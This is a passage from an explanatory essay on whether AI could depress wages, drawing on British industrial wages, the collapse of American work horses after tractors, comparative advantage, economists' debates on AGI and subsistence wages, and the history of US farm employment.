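Crafts thinks economists have expected too much of this period. Before 1830 there was little extra output to share, because the famous inventions were used in only part of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed 13.4 percent of workers. Britain had about 165,000 horsepower of steam in 1830, which The Economist compares to the power of 1,000 modern cars. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.02 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830, 0.20 points between 1830 and 1850, and 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870.

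Productivity growth also helps to explain the recovery in wages. Output per worker grew by 0.31 percent a year between 1800 and 1830 and by 0.92 percent a year over the next thirty years, while real wage growth rose from 0.15 to 1.01 percent a year. Slow productivity growth accounts for much of the slow growth in wages and for the timing of the improvement, though it does not explain why wages lagged behind output. As an explanation of the slow growth and the timing, it is better supported than Allen's shift toward profits or the political explanation.

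Crafts says the Industrial Revolution is "not a template" for a technology that raises productivity at labor's expense, but this does not rule out such a technology. The Economist similarly calls mass unemployment caused by AI unprecedented but not impossible.

### What each explanation predicts for AI

If AI follows the pattern Allen describes, profits will rise first, because companies will need far more data centers and power stations, and wages will catch up once they have built them. The blog Conversable Economist draws a similar hope from his work, that the forces behind such a pause in wage growth can eventually reverse it. But Allen's mechanism applies only if the new capital requires workers, as a mill did in 1840. If AI can do a job by itself, nobody will pay a person much more for that job than the AI costs, however many data centers companies build. A shortage of capital might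 also end sooner this time, because AI companies can raise money around the world, while Britain depended on the savings of its own property owners.

The population explanation is alarming if AI systems count as workers, because a company can copy software far faster than families can raise children. The supply of labor for some kinds of work could then grow much faster than it did in 1820. If only people count, the explanation is more reassuring, since the workforces of many rich countries are growing slowly or shrinking.

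If expensive food was the main reason British real wages lagged behind output, people should watch the prices of things that AI does not make cheaper. If AI cuts the cost of software and legal advice while rents keep rising, a tenant who buys little software or legal advice gains almost nothing, even if employers spend as large a share of their revenue on wages as before. Building more homes might then raise real wages more than regulating AI would.

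If Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation is right, the same AI will have different effects in different countries, and workers will do better where they have more say and where employers use AI to give them new tasks. *Rebalancing AI* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2023) proposes taxing labor and equipment more equally, funding research into AI that assists workers, and giving employees a voice in how employers use AI. Acemoglu and Johnson worry most about "so-so automation", such as self-checkout machines, which replace cashiers but save too little to create much work elsewhere. Their argument will look weak if wages rise just as fast in countries where workers have little power.

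Crafts's account implies that if AI spreads as slowly as steam did, output and wages will both grow slowly for a long time. If AI spreads much faster, the British case offers little guidance. The Economist suggests watching for growth in American output per person above 2.5 percent a year, a rate the world's leading economy has never sustained, together with weak real wages and a jump in corporate profits. It also expects any large job losses to come in a recession, when companies have to cut costs, as most of America's past losses of routine jobs did.

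## Horses, engines and the comparison with human workers

British wages eventually caught up with output, but the number of American work horses never recovered after tractors replaced them. Farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and fewer than 3 million by 1960, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001). People who think AI could make most workers unnecessary often cite this collapse. They get some of the numbers wrong, but the collapse did happen, and whether it could happen to people depends on why owners stopped keeping horses.

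### Counting the horses

Published figures for the peak American horse population range from about 20 million to 27 million, mainly because they cover different animals. Some include mules, which more than half of southern farms kept in 1920. Some leave out animals in towns and mines, and others leave out animals too young to work.

In the table below, the figure for all horses comes from the census counts in *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925), a US Department of Agriculture bulletin. The figure for farm horses alone comes from *1938* (2013), a blog post that reprints old farm statistics. The largest figure comes from the economist Brian Albrecht's *You are not a horse* (2026), and the other two come from Olmstead and Rhode.

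| Animals counted | Highest figure | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Horses on farms | 21.4 million | 1915 |
| All horses | 23.0 million | 1910 |
| Horses and mules on farms | 26.7 million | 1918 |
| Horses and mules on farms, aged three and over | 20.7 million | 1923 |
| All horses and mules | 27.3 million | 1920 |

Albrecht calls all 27.3 million animals horses, but the total must include mules. The 1920 census counted 19.8 million horses and 5.4 million mules on farms, and 1.7 million horses elsewhere. That is 26.9 million before adding the mules that worked in towns and mines. Also, 1910 was probably not the peak for all horses, since the census came only once a decade. The number of horses on farms kept rising until 1915 while the number in towns fell, so the total may have reached about 24 million around then.

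Writers also exaggerate the speed of the collapse. Conffab, a website for conference talks, quotes an essay that says 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that the pulling power of farm animals fell by 53 percent in those years. A fall of nearly 90 percent took the four decades after 1918.

### Why railways needed more horses

For most of the nineteenth century, the number of horses grew alongside the number of engines. USDA figures for horses and mules rise from 4.3 million in 1840 to about 27 million in 1910. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a 2025 essay, explains why, mostly with English examples. A horse towing a canal boat could move about fifty times as much cargo as a horse pulling a cart, so some observers expected canals to reduce the need for horses, but cheap transport led people to ship far more goods.

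Railways had a similar effect. In early 1830, twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester. By 1833, after the railway opened, only one was left. But trains could not deliver to a shop or a farm, so more rail traffic meant more work for horses at both ends of the line. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The productivity effect on horses that served the stations was larger than the displacement effect on coach horses.

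In a Hoover Institution interview, Matthew Lowenstein says some people expected canals, railways and even bicycles to replace the horse. They were right that machines could eventually do so, but they underestimated the difficulty. Sometime after 1910, a Utah newspaper item headed *More Horses* reported with surprise that the number and price of horses were still rising despite the motor vehicle.

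In 1910, anyone extrapolating from the previous seventy years of data would have predicted more horses. The number of horses had grown because railways needed them for short trips that no engine could yet make, and the growth ended when one could. The argument that AI will create jobs because earlier machines did has the same weakness, since that pattern could end if AI can do the work earlier machines left to people.

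### Tractors mattered more than cars

In 1900, 86.8 percent of American horses lived on farms and ranges, according to Roberts in *Number And Value Of Horses*, so the common picture of cars pushing horses off city streets leaves out most of them. Cars and trucks quickly replaced most of the others. The census counted 3.2 million horses off farms in 1910 and 1.7 million in 1920, and Olmstead and Rhode cite an estimate of 380,000 by 1925. Trucks also took over some hauling on farms, but replacing horses in plowing and harvesting required tractors.

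The first gasoline tractors were huge. They could plow and drive threshing machines but not weed between rows of growing corn, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. The Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor that could work among growing crops. Rubber tires, which one manufacturer introduced in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling too. But in 1940 only 23 percent of farms had a tractor, and four-fifths of those also kept horses or mules. Tractors did not outnumber horses and mules on American farms until 1954, according to Southeast AgNet (2026).

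Breeders cut back on raising horses well before farmers stopped using them. Olmstead and Rhode found that when the price of a grown horse fell by 10 percent relative to the cost of raising one, and stayed there, breeders produced about 7 to 9 percent fewer colts per horse. By the mid-1920s, the main breeding states typically had less than a third as many licensed studs as ten years earlier. Animals then made up only 15 to 30 percent of new investment in farm power, although they still did most of the work.

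Officials misread the decline as a shortage. Time magazine reported in the 1920s that the Department of Agriculture was advising farmers to breed more mares. The population collapsed mainly because breeders stopped replacing animals that died. Farmers mostly kept working the animals they had, whose average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. Relatively few were slaughtered; federally inspected slaughterhouses took 6 percent of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940.

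Falling horse and hay prices slowed the change by making it worthwhile to put off buying a tractor. The real price of a grown horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925, and hay became cheaper partly because tractors freed land that had grown feed. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 percent of farms had tractors in 1925, but horse prices had already halved since 1920. Northern farms and cities needed fewer horses, and some tractor dealers in California shipped the horses they took in trade to the South. Southern horses lost value before tractors could do their work, much as British linen weavers lost pay before anyone applied the power loom to linen.

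### The manure crisis of 1894

According to a popular and more cheerful story about city horses, the London *Times* predicted in 1894 that every street in the city would be under nine feet of manure within fifty years, and then the car eliminated the problem. Access Magazine repeats the prediction as fact, as does a Hoover Institution article, which concludes that the free market solved the problem in about 25 years.

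Nobody has found the article in the *Times*. *Great horse manure crisis of 1894*, an encyclopedia entry, traces the quotation to a 2004 article by Stephen Davies and notes that the newspaper rejected the attribution in 2018. 99% Invisible's *The Big Crapple* originally included the crisis and a planning conference supposedly connected with it, but the editors later withdrew both.

The filth was real. According to the Hoover article, New York's 100,000 working horses dropped about 2.5 million pounds of manure a day, or 25 pounds each. But cars cleaned the streets by replacing the horses, so the story is reassuring about AI only if workers are in the position of the pedestrians rather than the horses.

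### Leontief's forecast

The Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison between horses and workers famous, and was already using it in 1966. *‘Humans could go the way of horses’* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the usual quotation, which gives the paper its title, is a later abridgment. In the 1983 version, Leontief wrote that the role of people as the most important factor of production was "bound to diminish", just as the role of horses had diminished and then disappeared.

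This looked plausible at the time. American unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982, and each recession seemed to leave more people out of work than the last. But unemployment then fell and has generally stayed far below that level. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* adds that median real pay has not fallen as Leontief feared, though by 2025 it was not much above its 1979 level.

So his forecast has failed as a prediction of mass unemployment. But his sentence was about how much production depends on people, which the labor share measures better than the unemployment rate. People also return to the comparison when jobs are scarce. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Greenspun's blog post *unemployed = 21st century draft horse?* applied it to people who had lost their jobs.

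### When a horse is worth keeping

A horse's marginal product is the extra plowing or hauling a farm gets from having one more horse. A farmer gains from keeping the horse only if that work is worth enough to cover its feed and care. If a machine does the same work more cheaply, the value of the horse's work falls even though the horse is as strong as before.

The following invented numbers show one horse's yearly accounts at three dates. The pattern is close to what Olmstead and Rhode describe.

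| | Before the tractor | Early tractors | Better tractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the horse's work | $120 | $90 | $60 |
| Feed | $70 | $50 | $35 |
| Care and shelter | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Left for the owner | $20 | $10 | –$5 |

Suppose that raising a colt costs $150 and that it then works for ten years. Before the tractor, a working horse earns $20 a year more than its upkeep, or $200 in total, ignoring interest, so breeding is profitable. Early tractors lower the value of its work, and the total falls to $100, or $10 a year. The farmer keeps using the horses already in the barn, since each still earns more than its upkeep, but stops breeding new ones. When better tractors arrive, even a healthy grown horse costs more to keep than it earns.

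In this example, the price of feed halves, but the horse still becomes unprofitable because care and shelter cost as much as before. If care had cost $20, the horse would have covered its costs. *Learning (more)* suggests the same explanation in reply to a reader who asked why cheaper hay did not save the horse. Similarly, if housing and food stay expensive, even a modest fall in pay could leave some workers unable to live on their wages.

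What happened to horses could happen to human workers only if AI met two conditions. It would have to be able to do nearly all the work that people could move into, including work that does not exist yet, and be cheap enough to push the pay for that work below what a person needs to live on. Cheap AI that could do only some jobs would hurt the people in those jobs, as the shearing frame hurt the croppers, but other people would still have paying work.

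### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists who reject the horse comparison often appeal to comparative advantage, which would make it worthwhile to trade with people even if AI were better at everything. This is correct, but it was also true of horses, so it doesn't distinguish people from them.

*Learning (more)* gives the example of a horse that can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight in a day (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor that can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it plows, while the horse gives up only 5. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in plowing.

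A farmer with three acres to plow could use the tractor for all of them, which would take three-fifths of its day and leave time for 20 ton-miles of hauling. If the horse plows one of those acres, the tractor can do 30 ton-miles. The horse adds 10 ton-miles a day, so using it is better than leaving it idle, as trade theory predicts.

The farmer's decision to keep the horse depends on the price of hauling. At 10 cents a ton-mile, the extra hauling is worth $1 a day, which covers the 80 cents for feed and care. If competition among tractors and trucks cuts the price to 5 cents, the horse adds only 50 cents a day, and the farmer sells it even though its comparative advantage in plowing hasn't changed.

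The number of tractors matters too. The horse is useful here because it frees a tractor that has other work to do. If a second tractor can do the horse's acre for 30 cents, nobody will pay more than 30 cents for the horse to do it. Similarly, a person working alongside AI is valuable for the AI time they save, and that time is worth little if companies can cheaply run more copies of the AI.

Comparative advantage therefore gives more support to the cautious position of Mokyr and colleagues, who accepted that some wages might need a public supplement, than to the popular claim that AI cannot push wages below what people need to live on.

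### Barnett and Tabarrok on wages below subsistence

In early 2025, Matthew Barnett and the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok debated whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push wages below subsistence. Tabarrok had argued that AGI would not make human labor worthless. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) defined AGI as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He estimated a 1 in 3 chance that it would push wages below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

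Barnett starts from a standard formula:

output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

Here L is labor, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b are fractions that measure how much output responds to each. In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labor, which is

wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ.

If AGI can do everything workers do, running more of it amounts to adding workers. Suppose a Cobb-Douglas production function in which labor's exponent, a, is 0.6 and capital's, b, is 0.4, and suppose AGI multiplies the supply of labor by ten. If capital and technology stay the same, the wage falls by about 60 percent. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage returns to where it started.

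Barnett's deeper worry is that investment cannot expand some inputs, such as land. If a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and land accounts for the remaining 0.1, the wage falls by 21 percent even when labor and capital both grow tenfold. Barnett thinks better technology might make up for this for many years, but he expects innovation to run into physical limits eventually, while the number of AGI systems keeps growing. A human-only economy has a floor under wages, because workers who cannot afford food stop competing for jobs. AGI systems that cost less to run than a person needs to live on would remove that floor.

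Barnett's claim is about wages, and he says people could still live well on dividends, government payments or charity. His probabilities are guesses, not derived from his formula. The formula does show that wages can be too low to buy food even when workers have a comparative advantage.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, accepted that such an outcome was possible but thought it unlikely. He gave three reasons why people would do better than horses did.

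Tabarrok's main reason is that engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses, while AI is not a perfect substitute for people. A machine is a perfect substitute in this sense if it does the work of the same number of horses or people at every task. If an AI system can do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists, people can specialize in economics, and more AI then makes each person's work more productive. Tabarrok admits that pay could still fall if AI made the things people produce cheap enough.

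The second reason is that people, unlike horses, can use new machines. A farmer with a tractor grows far more than a farmer with a plow, and still makes a living even though food prices have plummeted. The third reason is that people own the AI and will spend much of the income from it on things other people make.

The first argument conflicts with the history. Tabarrok says engines were about 100 times better than horses at all their tasks, but for decades tractors were good at plowing and useless for weeding between rows, so many farmers kept both. Horses and tractors were imperfect substitutes until manufacturers improved the tractor, task by task. Horses stayed in use while they were still better at some tasks, and AI's uneven abilities may likewise protect people only until AI improves at the tasks it does badly.

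*Learning (more) from horse employment history* disagrees with Tabarrok and concludes that no economic law would prevent permanent mass unemployment if AGI arrived. It also sketches a model relevant to Tabarrok's second argument. In this model, some of the economy's capital equips people, and the rest works without them. Investors put money wherever it earns more, so as full automation improves, they buy less equipment for people. If equipment owners receive a third of the income from work that people do, wages avoid falling only if the technology people use improves at least a third as fast as full automation. At that share, if full automation improves by 10 percent a year and the technology people use by 2 percent, the model implies that wages fall by about 2 percent a year and halve in about 35 years.

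So farmers with tractors prospered because nobody could yet sell a tractor that farmed without them. However, the model assumes that people and machines make the same product and that buyers do not care which made it. Tabarrok denies this in his third argument.

### Where the saved money goes

Albrecht develops that third argument most fully. He defines the horse outcome strictly, as demand for human labor falling to zero. No spending would then pay for human work at any stage of production. The money spent on a cup of coffee, for example, helps pay a barista, a roaster, a trucker and the people who built the truck, and all of those jobs would have to disappear.

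When AI makes something cheaper, buyers spend the savings on something else. In Albrecht's account, labor demand depends on total spending, how much of it goes to products that involve human work, and how much work each one takes. American consumers have moved toward services as goods have become cheaper, and service businesses pay a larger share of their income to workers. Albrecht cites research that attributes over three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes rather than changing prices. If so, people made richer by AI may spend more on restaurants and therapists, not just on whatever AI makes cheap.

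He also works out how much human work might survive an extreme case. Suppose AI takes over 85 percent of the economy completely, and in the other 15 percent at least 30 percent of spending pays for human labor. The labor share is then at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5 percent.

Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but it depends on the 15 and 30 percent he assumed. If the labor share is now about 60 percent and fell to this bound, total output would have to grow more than thirteenfold for workers as a group to earn as much as before. Albrecht is right that this could happen.

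Whether demand falls to zero is also the wrong test. Demand for horses never did, and farms still had nearly 3 million horses and mules in 1960. Horses fared badly because the work most of them could do was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. A labor market would pass Albrecht's test even if most people could not earn enough to eat, as long as a minority earned good money as surgeons and musicians.

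Albrecht also reports a different objection from the economist Philip Trammell, who argues that AI will keep inventing products that compete with whatever people still make. Original Coca-Cola once had half of the American soda market, but its share fell below 20 percent as diet drinks, flavored versions and energy drinks multiplied, even though many people still liked it. Human work could lose market share in the same way. Albrecht replies that people value exclusivity, especially in human work. In one experiment, buyers valued a human-made artwork 44 percent more when others could not have it, compared with 21 percent for an AI-made one. This supports a market for art, but it is weak evidence about warehouse work or accounting, where few customers know who did the job.

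In *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), the economist Luis Garicano considers what remains scarce and concludes that people become like horses only if three conditions hold at once. AI must be able to work without any human involvement, there must be more computing capacity than tasks to use it on, and it must cost too much to turn people's vague needs into new tasks that AI can attempt. He illustrates the first condition with radiology. Some AI models beat radiologists on benchmarks by 2017, but demand for radiologists reached a record because hospitals still needed a person to handle unusual cases and take responsibility.

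To illustrate the third condition, suppose an AI system succeeds at 80 percent of tasks and each success is worth $1, so a new task is worth 80 cents on average. If specifying the task and checking the result costs 30 cents, companies keep creating tasks until they run short of computing capacity, which then earns 50 cents per task. A person who saves some of that capacity is worth paying. If specifying and checking costs 90 cents, nobody creates new tasks, spare computers sit idle, and people who know less than the AI lose their jobs. Garicano's model shows when wages stay above zero, but even a wage well above zero may not cover a week's food.

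Goldman Sachs's near-term forecast is much more moderate. Edwards reports that in January 2026 the bank's analysts Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong estimated that AI could automate 25 percent of American work hours. They expected it to raise labor productivity by 15 percent and to displace 6 to 7 percent of jobs, or roughly 10 million, while companies adopt it. But they expected the unemployment rate to rise by only about 0.6 percentage points at its peak, or 1 million people, because the losses would be spread over years and most displaced workers would find other jobs.

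Briggs and Dong estimated job losses from AI using the number of jobs lost to earlier productivity gains. They also noted that only 40 percent of workers are in occupations that existed 85 years ago. Their estimate is a reasonable guide if AI affects jobs as earlier technology did, but it cannot test that assumption. A similar calculation for horses in 1910, based on the effects of canals and railways, would not have predicted that tractors would replace them.

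### Which human advantages would last

Unlike horses, people can own property, vote and buy things. They can also learn new work, which horses can do only to a limited extent. Each of these differences helps workers today, but some would help less than others if AI could do nearly all tasks.

In *AI, Labor, and the Parable of the Horse*, Horton puts most weight on the ability to learn new work. He thinks horses failed because they could only push and pull. A truck driver who loses his job can become a construction laborer, a mechanic or a forklift operator at similar pay. An accountant has few comparable options without long retraining, so Horton thinks highly paid specialists are more like horses than low-paid workers are.

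People's ability to learn new work, the most common answer to the horse comparison, is a good argument when machines take over one occupation at a time. But if AI and robots could do nearly all tasks, they could also do the other jobs a displaced driver might move to. Retraining would help only if people could learn new work before AI did, and a company can copy a trained AI system much faster than it can train a person. The ability to learn would therefore give workers little protection in the case that matters most. It would still help if even a few necessary tasks required a person and many people could learn to do them.

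Property would protect people for longer. A horse got nothing from the tractor that replaced it, but a person who owns shares in AI companies could grow richer even as their wages fell. This protects people in proportion to what they own, and many workers own very little. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that money is surprisingly bad at buying top talent today. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had much better funding for most of its history, but SpaceX overtook it. If money could buy AI as capable as the best engineers, rich people would need talented poor people less, and talent would no longer be much of a route to wealth.

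The right to vote does not depend on how much a person's work is worth, so it too could survive, and voters could tax the owners of AI to pay everyone an income. Horses had only their owners and breeders to speak for them. The Horse Association of America blamed tractors for farm bankruptcies in the early 1920s, but farmers bought tractors anyway. People can defend their own interests, though they could no longer gain power by striking if employers did not need their work. Their income would then depend on governments continuing to respond to them as voters.

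Tabarrok and Albrecht both stress that people are the economy's customers. That is true, but people without wages can buy things only if they have property or the government supports them, so buying power is not a separate protection. Buyers' preferences would still decide which jobs remained. Some people will presumably pay for a human teacher, nurse or singer even when AI is as good, just as racing and pony rides still require a horse. The United States had about 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, almost all for recreation. That is about a fifth of the number of horses and mules it had in 1920, when most of them worked.

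## Farm machines and the fall in farm employment

The most common reassurance about AI and jobs is based on farming, which once employed most Americans and now employs fewer than 2 percent of them. Farmers and their children found other work, unlike the horses that tractors replaced. *US Farms Still Feed the World But Farm Jobs Dwindle*, from strategy+business, gives the usual figures, a fall from 41 percent of the workforce in 1900 to 1.9 percent in 2000. The figures are about right, but they don't show when people left farming, why they left, or what happened to those who had wanted to stay.

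### The share fell long before the number did

The figures up to 1960 in the table below come from USDA's *Farm Labor, Use of Fertilizer, Farm Expenditures, and Cash Rent*, part of the 1959 Census of Agriculture. The 2001 figures come from Infoplease's *Farm and Nonfarm Labor Force, 1940–2005* and exclude the unemployed. The figures cover people aged 10 and over before 1940, 14 and over from 1940 to 1960, and 16 and over in 2001.

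| Year | Farm workers (millions) | Share of all workers (%) | Other workers (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 2.1 | 71.8 | 0.8 |
| 1830 | 2.8 | 70.5 | 1.2 |
| 1840 | 3.7 | 68.6 | 1.7 |
| 1850 | 4.9 | 63.7 | 2.8 |
| 1860 | 6.2 | 58.9 | 4.3 |
| 1870 | 6.8 | 53.0 | 6.1 |
| 1880 | 8.6 | 49.4 | 8.8 |
| 1890 | 9.9 | 42.6 | 13.4 |
| 1900 | 10.9 | 37.5 | 18.2 |
| 1910 | 11.6 | 31.0 | 25.8 |
| 1920 | 11.4 | 27.0 | 31.0 |
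| 1930 | 10.5 | 21.4 | 38.4 |
| 1940 | 8.8 | 17.1 | 42.9 |
| 1950 | 6.9 | 11.6 | 52.2 |
| 1960 | 4.1 | 6.0 | 63.9 |
| 2001 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 134.6 |

The claim that "most Americans farmed" is wrong for 1900. Farmers and farmhands were then either 41 percent of the workforce or, as in the table, 37.5 percent. They last made up a majority in the 1870s.

The starting date matters even more for the number of workers. Between 1820 and 1910, farming's share of the workforce fell from 72 to 31 percent, but the number of farm workers rose more than fivefold. The share could fall without anyone losing a farm job because other work was growing faster. The number of farm workers then fell by about a quarter between 1910 and 1940, and by 54 percent between 1940 and 1960. The second drop accounts for about half of all the farm jobs lost between 1910 and 2001.

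The change in farm employment looks gentle over the 180 years from 1820, but farming lost more than half its workers in the twenty years after 1940. Those twenty years are a better comparison for people who worry that AI will take the jobs they have now, because the number of farm jobs grew every decade for most of the longer period.

The counts in the table are approximate. Government estimates for 1959 range from 4.7 million farm workers in the winter to 7.2 million in June, and even the lowest is above the table's figure for 1960. But no plausible correction would remove the steep fall after 1940.

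The claim that farm employment fell without mass unemployment also needs qualifying, because about a quarter of American workers were unemployed at the worst point of the Great Depression. Few economists put much of the blame on farm machinery, but the movement off farms reversed when the towns had no jobs. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Farms and Farm Structure*, report that between 1931 and 1933 about 750,000 more people moved to farms than left them. The rapid decline in farm employment came later, during the Second World War and the postwar boom, when jobs were plentiful.

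### Push and pull

People leave farming either because farms need fewer of them or because they can earn more elsewhere, such as in factories or offices. Economists call the first cause push and the second pull. Machines can push workers out, and so can government policies.

Farm machines could easily push workers out, because people buy only a little more food when it gets cheaper (the elasticity of demand is below 1). *In the Long Run* (Torgerson, 2003) attributes the fall in farming's share of employment between 1948 and 1970 largely to rising labor productivity, which it credits to machinery, pesticides, fertilizers and better breeds. But farmers may have bought machines because their workers had already left, so this doesn't settle whether machines pushed workers out or other jobs drew them away.

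Suppose a county has 1,000 farm workers who earn $5 a day. If a new machine lets farmers manage with 600, the other 400 compete for the remaining jobs, and pay falls to perhaps $4. If instead a factory opens and hires 400 of them at $7, farmers have to offer more to keep the rest, and a machine that cost too much when labor was $5 a day becomes worth buying. Either way, the county ends up with 600 farm workers and more machines, but farm pay falls in the first case and rises in the second.

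Historians look at how farm wages changed and whether the machines arrived before or after the workers left. They also look for events that changed only the supply of workers or only the demand for them, such as a flood that drove workers away or a law that sent them home.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The clearest evidence that machines pushed workers out of farm jobs comes from England, where farm laborers rioted in 1830 in the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing. Within two years, over 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities took place across 45 counties. One of the main targets was the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Laborers had threshed by hand in winter, when farms had little other work, and earned up to half of their winter income from it. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five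 times as much, and a water-powered one about ten times as much. Farmers could also employ women and boys to run the machines.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. To locate the machines, they searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them and added machines listed in official surveys of farming. Across 9,674 parishes, riots broke out in 26.1 percent of those with a recorded machine and in 13.6 percent of the others.

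That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, and parishes with machines may have been unusual in other ways. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots. The soil probably affected the riots only through the machines, since parishes with heavy and light soils had similar levels of unrest before 1830 and spent similar amounts on poor relief.

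By this method, each additional machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots. That can't be right, because the roughly 600 machines in the data would then have caused more than the roughly 3,000 riots recorded. The estimate is probably too high because most machines never appeared in an advertisement. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had an advertisement for one. If advertisements covered about one machine in nine, the true effect was closer to 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

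The evidence on jobs is weaker. Caprettini and Voth say that winter unemployment was 7.6 percent where the machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere. Both figures are well below the average winter rate of 12.8 percent in their data, so they may instead be the increase from summer to winter. The machines made no difference to summer unemployment, as one would expect if the machines took away only winter work.

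Threshing machines seem to have caused less unrest where workers could find other jobs nearby. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because they could not apply the soil method to such small groups. Still, the results fit what happened in the United States. Olmstead and Rhode note that threshers there also greatly reduced the need to keep a hired man over the winter, but nothing like the Swing riots followed. American farming was adding workers every decade, so a man who lost his winter work had a better chance of finding another job.

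### When the workers left first

In 1927 the Mississippi River broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Planters in the region depended on Black laborers and sharecroppers (tenants who paid rent with part of the crop). Many of these workers and their families ended up in Red Cross camps that local planters controlled. Guards whipped people who tried to escape. Plantation owners could apply to have their workers sent back, but thousands went north instead.

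Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used the 1927 Mississippi flood to test whether farms mechanize when they lose workers. They followed 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee from 1900 to 1970 and compared them by how much of each had flooded. By 1930 the Black share of the population in flooded counties had fallen by about 14 percent relative to unflooded ones. By 1940 a completely flooded county had 46 to 81 percent more farm equipment, by value, than it would have had without the flood. The estimate varies with which other differences between counties they control for.

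The equipment gap between flooded counties and others kept growing after the flood. If planters had only been replacing what the water ruined with something newer, the gap should have appeared at once and then closed as other counties replaced their old equipment. Hornbeck and Naidu also checked counties beside other large southern rivers and found no similar change. Their results support the view that losing workers can cause mechanization, although the process was slow. By 1940 the flood had added only about four tractors per hundred farms. Land values did not jump, which suggests that planters expected no benefit from modernizing and helps explain why they tried so hard to keep their workers.

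The Johnson administration ended the bracero program on December 31, 1964. Since 1942, the program had brought Mexican laborers to American farms for a season at a time, eventually almost half a million a year. President Kennedy had said they were hurting the wages and job prospects of American farm workers.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, checked whether American workers gained. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros had made up more than 20 percent of seasonal farm workers. If farmers had kept farming the same way, wages in a typical one of these states should have risen by about 12 percent. But wages rose no faster than in states that had used few braceros, and more slowly than in states that had used none. Americans also did not take more seasonal farm jobs as a result.

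Clemens and colleagues think few unauthorized Mexican workers replaced the braceros, because officials recorded that over 99.5 percent of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 went home, and border arrests did not rise much in the next few years.

Farmers adopted machines or cut production instead. California tomato growers had been able to buy a harvesting machine for several years, but few did until the braceros left. Then they adopted it almost at once. Ohio growers, who had not lost workers, did not adopt it as quickly. States that had relied on braceros mostly grew less of the crops that no machine could pick, such as lettuce and strawberries.

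This finding makes it harder to use wages to tell whether machines pushed workers out of farming or other jobs pulled them away. Hundreds of thousands of workers were gone, but farm pay did not jump, because growers could buy machines instead of paying more. Flat farm wages therefore don't prove that machines drove workers out, although rising wages are good evidence that workers were scarce.

### The cotton picker and the Great Migration

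About six million Black southerners moved to the North and West between 1910 and 1970, in what historians call the Great Migration. The mechanical cotton picker came too late to have pushed them out of work in the first half of that period, though it is a popular explanation for the migration. In 1945 the country had only 107 cotton-picking machines, almost all of them in the Southwest rather than the old cotton states. It had about 4,000 in 1950 and 38,000 in 1961, and by 1970 machines picked nearly the whole crop.

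The mechanical cotton picker could have pushed workers off farms in the 1950s and 1960s, but scholars still disagree about how much it did. In Hornbeck and Naidu's summary, Richard Day in 1967, and later Wayne Grove and Craig Heinicke, emphasized the workers it displaced, while Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev, and later Donald Holley, argued that planters bought it because they were short of workers. Both can be true, since people who left for Chicago gave planters a reason to buy machines, which then displaced workers who had stayed.

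The South had also been slow to buy tractors, which reduced the labor needed to plant and tend cotton by about 30 percent but did not reduce the labor needed to harvest it. A planter who used a tractor in the spring still needed all his workers in the fall, and those he had let go might not come back. It was safer to keep whole families on yearly contracts, and a planter who did that saved little by buying a tractor.

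The New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression, helped break up this system. From 1933 the government paid landowners to grow less cotton, to raise its price. They had to pass some of the money to their tenants, but a landowner who farmed with hired hands could keep all of it. He also needed fewer people, since he was planting less. Economic historians such as Warren Whatley have argued that the payments led planters to remove tenants. The same people were then available to hire by the day at harvest time, so planters could finally use tractors for the rest of the year.

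It is hard to say how many tenants lost their land because of the payments, since tractors were spreading and cotton prices had collapsed in the same years. Whatever the cause, a sharecropper who lost his place in 1935 had to look for work in towns where many people were already unemployed.

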